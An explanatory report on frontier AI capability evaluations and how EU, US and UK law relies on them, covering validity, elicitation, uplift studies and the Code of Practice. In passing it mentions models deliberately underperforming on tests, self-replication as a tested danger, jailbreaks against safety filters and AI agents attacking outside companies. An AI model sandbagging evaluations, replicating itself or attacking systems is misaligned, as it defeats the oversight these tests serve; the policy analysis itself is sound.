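# Immature evaluation science and the legal duties of frontier AI developers

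## What is a frontier model evaluation, and why do legal duties rest on it?

A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of what one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time can do or tends to do. Developers, the companies that train these models, run many such tests, some to measure progress and others to look for dangers. The dangers they most often test for are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

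Since 2023 this kind of testing has moved from company practice into law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls the EU the first mover in government-mandated evaluations of general-purpose models. Most large developers also publish a safety framework, which describes the capabilities they test for and what they will do when those capabilities appear.

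*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind these frameworks in four steps. Evaluators first list the ways a model could cause harm, then design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones. Next, they try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If it can, the developer acts, for example by withholding the model until the risk is addressed.

### From a test score to a release decision

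A person with little laboratory training might ask a model for help producing a dangerous virus. Evaluators cannot legally or safely run a full test of that scenario, so they might begin with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

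Inferring from that score that the model can troubleshoot virology at expert level assumes construct validity, meaning that the test measures the property it is meant to measure. Where construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading", according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a system that predicts how long an employee will stay in a job. Even if the system correctly predicts that someone will leave early, an employer may be wrong to infer poor diligence, because people also leave over working conditions or better offers.

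The capability claim also needs reliability, which means that repeated tests of the same thing should give the same result. Suppose a model answers correctly when a tester asks how to synthesize a compound, but fails when the tester asks for the procedure to create it. The score then reflects the question's wording as well as the model's knowledge, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends several phrasings of each question. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that results can be highly sensitive to small differences in prompting and implementation.

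Elicitation matters most when the score is low. It is the effort (prompts, tools, additional training, computing time) that evaluators put into getting a model to show its full capability. In the baseline for one virology task, Zhang and colleagues scored a model's refusal to answer as zero, so a model that could answer but refused got the same score as one that could not. Some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models purely for testing, to avoid this confusion.

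Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability assessments show what a model can do but don't directly measure the risk it poses, and that developers have little guidance on how to use the results in a risk estimate. In the virus example, the risk claim would be that novices with the model are appreciably more likely to succeed than novices with a search engine. This claim assumes that missing knowledge is what holds novices back, that they can get from the model what the evaluators got from it, and that the test result has external validity, meaning that it holds in real use.

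Two uplift studies of models from around mid-2025 show how much can change at this step. Such studies compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems on a screen, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), though the study had only 57 participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

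The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not exclude a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Participants with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, whereas models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If they are right, the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, and inaccurate advice from models, which was another, is becoming less of one.

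Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also co-wrote the on-screen study, make a stronger claim in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. No laboratory trial with 2026 models has yet settled the question.

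A decision based on a risk claim also assumes that the developer has a threshold for unacceptable risk, safeguards that work, and someone with the authority to refuse a release. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document it publishes about a model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic judged that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, at which a model would functionally replace rare expert talent. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1, a version with more permissive safeguards, only to vetted people and organisations.

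*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, observes that most of the finding on CB-2 depends on the model's failure to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated guidance during red-teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful help. A decision based on such failures also depends on every underlying assumption about elicitation, meaning how well the testers drew out what the model can do.

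### The kinds of assessment

Evaluations differ in how much of this chain they cover by observation and how much they leave to argument. Question sets cover the least, but developers use them widely because they are quick to run and allow comparison between models. LAB-Bench, for example, covers practical biology research tasks. Agent tasks give a model tools and a goal and score what it gets done. The model may have to repair a fault in real software or solve a "capture the flag" exercise, a security puzzle that imitates a limited part of a real attack. Red-teamers can follow up a half-useful answer, which a fixed list of questions cannot do, though the result then depends a good deal on who is asking. Uplift studies include the human user and take a lot of time; the laboratory trial ran to 39 sessions of four hours each.

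The Frontier Model Forum sorts assessments in another way, by the argument they serve.

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already evaluated. Anthropic reasoned like this about Claude Opus 5. It assessed that the model did not exceed the chemical and biological risk of Claude Mythos 5, and therefore applied the same protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. Such a conclusion is only as good as the earlier judgement on which it leans.
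- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific capability that, in the view of domain experts, would remove an obstacle to severe harm, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory protocols. If the experts have picked the wrong obstacle, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in some way that nobody examined.
- A threat-simulation assessment takes people or models through a substantial part of an attack scenario, usually with safe substitutes for the dangerous steps. The laboratory trial comes close to this type. The Forum considers threat simulation the most direct measure of risk widely available, but too resource-intensive to apply to every model.

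Developers tend to begin with the quicker comparison, which takes days. If that does not settle the matter, they run bottleneck tests, which take from a few days to a couple of weeks. They typically do neither for models they expect to stay well below the frontier. How closely anyone examines a model therefore depends on an earlier judgement based on less evidence.

### Why lawmakers chose evaluations

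Product safety work normally starts from intended use. The maker of a medical device states what the device is for, and a regulator can ask whether it is safe for that purpose. A general-purpose model lacks this starting point because the same model drafts letters, corrects code and answers questions about virology, and other companies build it into their products. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk-management standards predate such models and address narrow systems. They argue that decision-makers assessing frontier models must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that the available frameworks for doing so remain immature.

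Developers cannot tell what a model can do by inspecting its design, because capabilities emerge during training and engineers do not build them in one at a time. Developers have to test the model to find out, and sometimes they do not know even then, according to Barnett and Thiergart, who also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He described predicting an untrained model's capabilities as "a fun guessing game".

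Older safety regimes draw heavily on accident records, but for AI these are also thin. Many AI incident databases consist of voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that caught the public's attention. Tests of the trained model were the most direct evidence left.

Lawmakers then said little about what the tests should contain. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act offers little guidance beyond this. A code of practice published in 2025 supplies more detail. Leaving the details out of the Act was reasonable because evaluation methods change quickly and a test written into a statute would soon be obsolete. But the Act's wording ties the duty to what the field can currently do, so a developer can match the state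 of the art and still have a weak test. Ziosi and colleagues report a significant shortage of widely adopted assessments of sufficient quality.

### A duty met, a conclusion unsupported

A developer can meet a formal duty to assess with an assessment that cannot support its conclusion. Suppose a developer runs the best available biology questions, documents its method, finds that the model scores below human experts, and concludes that the risk is acceptable. On a literal reading, it has done its duty. But whether the conclusion follows depends on construct validity, elicitation and the choice of bottleneck, and the developer can complete its file without examining any of these.

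Mukundan and colleagues argue that evidence has to support the particular claim for the particular use, and that neither accuracy nor reliability can substitute for that. They write mainly about AI systems that judge people, but the same principle applies to frontier models. A developer could report a model's score on virology questions with some confidence, but it would need much more evidence before telling a regulator that novices gain nothing from the model.

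In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers currently decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose that they made these choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

Barnett and Thiergart would go beyond visibility and require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop where they were inadequate. This would close the gap in principle, but a regulator who applied the rule strictly might have to halt a good deal of frontier development because, by their own account, many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, especially those about harm that a model might cause autonomously. They still think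 evaluations are worth running when the assumptions cannot be justified, since the results are informative, but they object to using those results as proof of safety.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: US President Joe Biden signs an executive order that requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the federal government.
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes the order.
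- 10 July 2025: The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the AI Act.
- 2 August 2025: The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) records.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers take effect. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, reports Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
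- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- 9 October 2026: The Commission convenes its scientific panel after AI agents attacked outside companies and websites. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring, reports Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.
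- 2 December 2026: An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery starts to apply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Here lawmakers could name the forbidden output directly, without resting the rule on a capability evaluation.

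## What does the EU code of practice require of an evaluation?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use. RGPD's *Article 55*, a web edition of the provision, sets out both duties.

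The first duty presupposes standard protocols, but the EU had no harmonised standard for this kind of testing. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a possible stopgap until one exists. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

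The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Developers that sign can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. Those that do not sign have the same duties under the Act and must show by other adequate means that they meet them, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) calls "comply or explain".

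However, the chapter's opening objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore find that a developer has breached Article 55 even if the developer followed every measure in the chapter. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says that signatories receive a presumption of conformity, which is more than this wording supports.

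### One model, from framework to report

Suppose a developer plans to sell access in the EU to a new model that may give better help with virology than its predecessor. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, that contains ten commitments. Seven of them affect what happens to the model before release.

The developer needs a safety framework in force at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework describes the developer's risk tiers, the safeguards required at each tier, and a forecast of when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It also sets trigger points, such as an amount of training compute, at which the developer runs quick and often automated tests. These tests need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, because they are meant only as an early warning. If a model's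 virology score jumps halfway through training, for example, the developer should widen the assessment or start a full one. Either way, it must complete a full assessment before release, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests frontier models, has published a template framework with sample wording and blanks to fill in.

**Risk identification.** The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and it decides which to add partly from earlier results for this model or similar ones. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reports considerable tension during drafting over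 whether to concentrate on extreme dangers, and finds almost no reference to fundamental rights in the four fixed risks. The developer then writes scenarios for each risk, such as a small group with little training using the model to obtain a known virus.

Most of the evaluation work happens during risk analysis. The developer collects background information from literature, incident records and experts, runs its evaluations, maps how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. Acceptable methods range from question sets to uplift studies, and the chapter requires none in particular. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour nobody anticipated. The final estimate may be a range of percentages or simply the word "moderate". A developer whose model outscores expert virologists must therefore take that result into account, but decides for itself how much risk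 the score represents.

**Acceptance decision.** The developer compares the analysis with the tiers in its own framework. Tiers for the four fixed risks must be measurable, refer to model capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer also adds a safety margin to account for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, safeguards that fail, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If the virology results fall just short of a tier, a large enough margin could lead the developer to treat the tier as reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures before going further, including withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and repeating the assessment.

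The developer might now add a filter that blocks dangerous virology answers and give fuller access only to vetted laboratories. Evaluators must then test the filter, and the developer uses their results to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. Capability results also affect security, because the developer must consider the model's current and expected capabilities when deciding which thieves to protect it against. The security commitment does not apply to a model weaker than one anybody can download.

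**Model report.** By the time the model goes on the market, the developer should have given the AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If the developer submits an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, the office can allow up to 15 more business days. The full report contains all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explains how the evaluators elicited and scored the model, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can reveal that a low score came from refusals or a software fault. Five are too few to show how often that happened, but the AI Office can ask for more. The developer publishes only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic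 risk.

The developer generally has to send an update to the report every six months for its most capable models. It must also revise the report when new findings materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations, or when better methods suggest that its risk assessment was materially inaccurate. This duty to revise is one of the chapter's most direct responses to the immaturity of evaluation science. If researchers showed that a virology test misses the skills that matter, the developer would need to revisit an earlier report that relied on the test.

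### What Appendix 3 demands of the tests

Appendix 3 sets the standards for evaluations in the full assessment. The first is scientific rigour, which covers internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means a result is accurate within the test setting. A developer might show it with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, and checks that the test questions did not leak into the training data. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

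The code does not use the term "construct validity". External validity partly overlaps with it, but the glossary's examples of how to show external validity are weak. One is to document how the test environment differs from the real world. A developer could list six ways in which a virology quiz differs from laboratory work and offer the list as support for external validity, though the differences might equally be a reason to doubt it.

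The rules on elicitation are more concrete. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model, and must reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, Samwald and colleagues require them to match two things:

- the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the risk scenario, so that if those people could plausibly fine-tune the model (train it further for their purpose), the evaluators should do so too
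- the tools and software with which people will probably use the model, including integrations that the developer is only considering.

This is a sensible standard because it ties the effort put into the test to the real-world danger. But it also depends heavily on the scenarios, which the developer writes itself. A developer that imagines only unskilled attackers has less effort to match. The separate requirement for state-of-the-art techniques limits how far it can exploit this.

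Evaluators must test a mitigation as broadly and deeply as the developer's reliance on it warrants. If the virology model is acceptable only because of its filter, the filter needs thorough testing, including with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The filter needs less testing if the model could not help an attacker even without it. Evaluators also have to consider whether a safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has already defeated it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

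Appendix 3 also requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Typical evidence of that knowledge would be a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. Teams should have adequate computing power, engineering support and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum time for evaluation for most risks and methods. This figure is an example, not a fixed rule, but the AI Office could cite it against a developer that gave its evaluators only a few days.

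Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The search could be, for instance, a public call open for 20 business days. If it fails, the developer must explain this in the model report and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In a field with few qualified evaluators, this exemption could let developers comply without any outside testing, as long as they looked for it.

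### When is a model "similarly safe"?

The comparison starts from a safe reference model. This can be a model that has completed the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received, or one that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

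The new model then has to pass three tests for the risk in question. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different risk scenario. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that suggests a material increase in risk. Where information is incomplete, the developer must leave a wide margin.

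The virology model would probably not qualify for the exemption, because its developer expects it to outperform its predecessor on the benchmarks. The exemption would suit a smaller or cheaper version much better, and repeating weeks of outside testing for such a version would waste the time of scarce evaluators. The exemption's weak point is that a model on sale before July 2025 can serve as the reference model without having gone through the chapter's procedure. A new model may therefore avoid external evaluation because it resembles one that nobody assessed to the same standard. If a reference model later loses its status, developers that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the work they skipped.

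### A standard that moves with the science

The code uses the phrase "state of the art" at nearly every stage, and its glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Best practice is what frontier AI developers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk at a given time. Developers therefore cannot lower the standard by all agreeing on a modest test. They may use a less advanced method only where it can conclusively rule out the risk.

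But neither the Act nor the chapter appoints anyone to declare regularly what counts as the forefront. The developer makes the first judgement and must keep a record of its reasons, which the AI Office can request. In a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting called for regular reviews of the chapter, such as every two years, emergency updates in rare cases, and continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the field develops.

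The code limits the word "appropriate" in a similar way. Scenarios, safety margins, mitigations and monitoring must all be appropriate, which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, not as whatever the developer thinks best. A regulator could use this definition against a convenient but uninformative test. It would still need evidence that the test was uninformative, and such evidence is often missing in an immature field.

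### The numbers that the drafters removed

Earlier drafts were more specific. The first, of 14 November 2024, was meant to offer clear objectives, measures and key performance indicators, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of 19 December 2024, proposed numerical targets for evaluations, though the drafters labelled them preliminary. The drafters also wanted key results on the most severe risks to be reviewed as thoroughly as submissions to a major machine-learning conference or journal.

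| | Target in the second draft | Requirement in the final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 75% of evaluations in a model report show high internal and external validity | Evaluations must have both, with no measure of how much is enough |
| Reproduction | Someone has reproduced 50% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier | Evaluations must be reproducible; independent reproduction is one way to show it |
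| Uncertainty | Developers report it for 100% of evaluations | Statistical significance and power are examples of how to show internal validity |
| Elicitation | Engineering hours at 75% of those on the largest internal non-safety project, for the highest tiers | State-of-the-art techniques, matched to likely misusers and expected use |

The third draft, dated 11 March 2025, contained no indicators, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version. They wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. LexisNexis (2025) described the change as a shift from prescriptive rules to expectations about results.

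Dropping some of these numbers did little harm. There is no agreed scale for "high" validity, so a developer that reported 75% would have been relying on its own opinions. The target for engineering hours measured effort, and a team can spend many hours on poor elicitation. It also fitted poorly with the drafters' own principle of avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics. The case for dropping the other two is weaker, because the AI Office could have checked, without settling any scientific dispute, whether a report states the uncertainty of a result and whether somebody else has reproduced it. The final version of the chapter is stricter in principle, since it requires rigour of every evaluation in the full assessment rather than three quarters of them, but it is harder to say when a developer has fallen short.

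### Flexibility, or a duty that developers write themselves?

In the second draft, the drafters defended what they called an outcome-based approach to safeguards, arguing that a fixed list might become outdated or even counterproductive. The same reasoning applies to tests. If the Code had named a set of virology questions in 2025, developers could have trained their models to do well on it. The final text also lets developers use a more efficient method if they can demonstrate equal or better safety, which gives them a reason to improve on existing tests.

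Proportionality is another argument for leaving evaluators room to vary their tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) links its case for proportionate testing to the chapter's procedure, which uses the results of light tests to decide whether more extensive ones are needed. If every model had to go through the same extensive protocol, evaluators would spend as much time on a minor update as on the most capable model of the year.

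The objection is that a developer writes the scenarios, chooses the tests, defines the risk tiers and then decides whether its own model is acceptable. Two companies could get the same virology score, place it in different tiers, release their models with different safeguards, and both claim to have followed the Code's safety and security chapter. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) makes a related complaint that the Code requires measurable risk tiers and thresholds for unacceptable risk but gives too little practical guidance on turning them into effective risk management.

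Signatories must justify these choices to the AI Office, which can reject them. This constrains signatories, but only if people who understand the tests read each report closely. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, might cover hundreds of models within a few years. A regulator could discuss what is appropriate with 15 developers but could hardly do so for hundreds of models.

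Immature science is a good reason to leave methods open, but a much weaker reason to let each developer decide how much risk the public should bear. That decision is a political judgement, and would be even if the tests were perfect. The drafters could have set a common limit on the probability or scale of harm without naming a test. The limit would have been difficult to enforce while estimates remain as loose as "moderate", but every developer would at least have had to assess risk against the same standard.

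CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nonetheless considers the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models, and describes it as a minimum standard of practice. That seems fair, since Article 55 itself does not mention misusers' abilities, time for evaluators or outside testing.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list, which it updates as it confirms signatures, names 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused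 the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it has the same evaluation commitments as the companies that signed the whole code. The Commission notes that xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Article 55 still requires Meta to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market. Meta must also persuade the AI Office that its own method of evaluation is adequate.

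## What did the United States and the safety institutes ask for before methods were settled?

The US government demanded safety-test results from AI developers almost two years before the EU published its Code. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies, so Biden needed a statute to reach private companies. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

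### Results first, guidance later

Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, 270 days to establish guidelines for red-teaming. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, 90 days to start requiring reports from developers. The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and results in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Reporting was therefore due to begin six months before the guidance it depended on was due.

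The order dealt with this gap through an interim rule. Until NIST had developed its guidance, developers had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
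- self-replication or propagation.

Section 4.2 required a company to report its test results whether it had run a careful biology trial or asked its model a dozen questions. It did not require anyone to run tests, so a company that had tested nothing had no results to report. It also did not say what a developer should do if a model's results were alarming.

This did very little to set a standard for evaluations, but it was a reasonable way for the government to learn what developers already knew, and it could work without settled methods. Officials could have seen which dangers each company was examining, though they could not have compared one company's results with another's.

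Applying the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" would also have required the kind of evaluation that NIST had yet to describe. The order defined such models partly by capability, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to show such a capability, and safeguards did not exempt it. For the time being, the order therefore used a training compute threshold of more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

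### What the agencies finished

On 26 July 2024, 270 days after President Biden signed the executive order on AI, the administration announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (White House, 2024) that agencies had completed every 270-day action on schedule. Some of the resulting documents were still drafts.

NIST published a final version of AI 600-1, which applies its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. In it, NIST acknowledged that existing pre-release tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use. NIST also finished its guidance on secure software development. The Energy Department expanded its testbeds (facilities for controlled testing) and its tools for evaluating models.

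The guidance closest to section 4.2 was AI 800-1, a draft that the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, had released for public comment. It described how developers could manage the risk of people misusing their models, but it did not set a standard test. A second draft followed in January 2025. The order had told NIST to "establish" guidelines, so the White House was generous in counting the task as complete on the basis of a draft.

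It is unclear whether the draft ended the interim rule. The rule applied "prior to the development of guidance", and a lawyer could argue that NIST had developed guidance once it published the draft. The answer would have made little practical difference, because a developer that followed AI 800-1 would still have had to choose its own tests.

The reporting duty took effect for a while. In January 2024 the White House said that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, including on safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office.

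The proposed rule therefore never bound anyone. AI 600-1 and AI 800-1 weren't binding either, because NIST wrote both as voluntary guidance. Of the order's measures on frontier evaluations, only the interim requirement to report existing results legally bound developers, and it lasted about a year.

### The British institute declines to certify

The British government chose to test models itself. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems", and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. No statute requires developers to hand over a model, so the institute depends on their cooperation.

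In October 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described its staff's first year. They had published test results for four language models and carried out several tests before release. But they thought the science was "too nascent" for certification, meaning a confident assurance that a particular system is safe. They offered more modest services: an independent check on companies' claims, advice on safeguards, and early warning for governments.

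Their account of their methods explains this caution. To elicit capabilities, they used prompting, fine-tuning, extra software tools and attempts to break safeguards, but said they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to approach what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. They refined their prompts on one set of tasks and scored models on another, because using the same tasks for both could lead them to overestimate a model. Performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was weak evidence about the others. Expert red-teamers gave deeper insight but usually tried each scenario only once.

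The institute was piloting three tiers of testing:

- Light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Staff rated their accuracy as low.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks and add manual elicitation, new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks and include full red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies.

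A worrying result at one tier triggers the next, so if a light test misses a danger, the heavier tests may never be run. The staff considered it an open scientific question how far light results can substitute for heavier ones. Nine months later, the EU's Code nonetheless allowed developers to skip external evaluation of a model based partly on lightweight benchmarks.

Even without an answer to that question, the institute's staff wrote and reviewed their methods, and the form their headline claims would take, before they received a model. This gives evaluators less freedom to choose a convenient conclusion when a release is days away. The institute also wanted to define in advance which results would count as crossing a dangerous capability threshold, but in October 2024 this was still an aim.

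The institute later tested many more models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems. It reported trends in capabilities and safeguards but did not approve models for release.

### The American institute changes its name

The US institute outlasted the order, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made it the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI. The centre has kept working on evaluation methods, including guidance on automated benchmarks (NIST AI 800-2).

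In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these agreements replaced earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the new administration's directives. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

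Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This gives CAISI better access than a duty to submit paperwork would. But NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the purpose as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a company does not have to change anything after a bad result.

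### A classified benchmark

Trump returned to testing before release on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much narrower than Biden's. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross that threshold. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

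The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Despite the agreement, the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

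There is a good case for keeping cyber test questions secret, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train for them. The case for also keeping the general method, or the quality checks on it, secret is weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. This would add some time and cost but provide a second opinion without making the questions public.

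### State laws that bind developers to their own methods

State legislators worked on their own binding rules, including SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. California's law is already in force. New York's law closely resembles it and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

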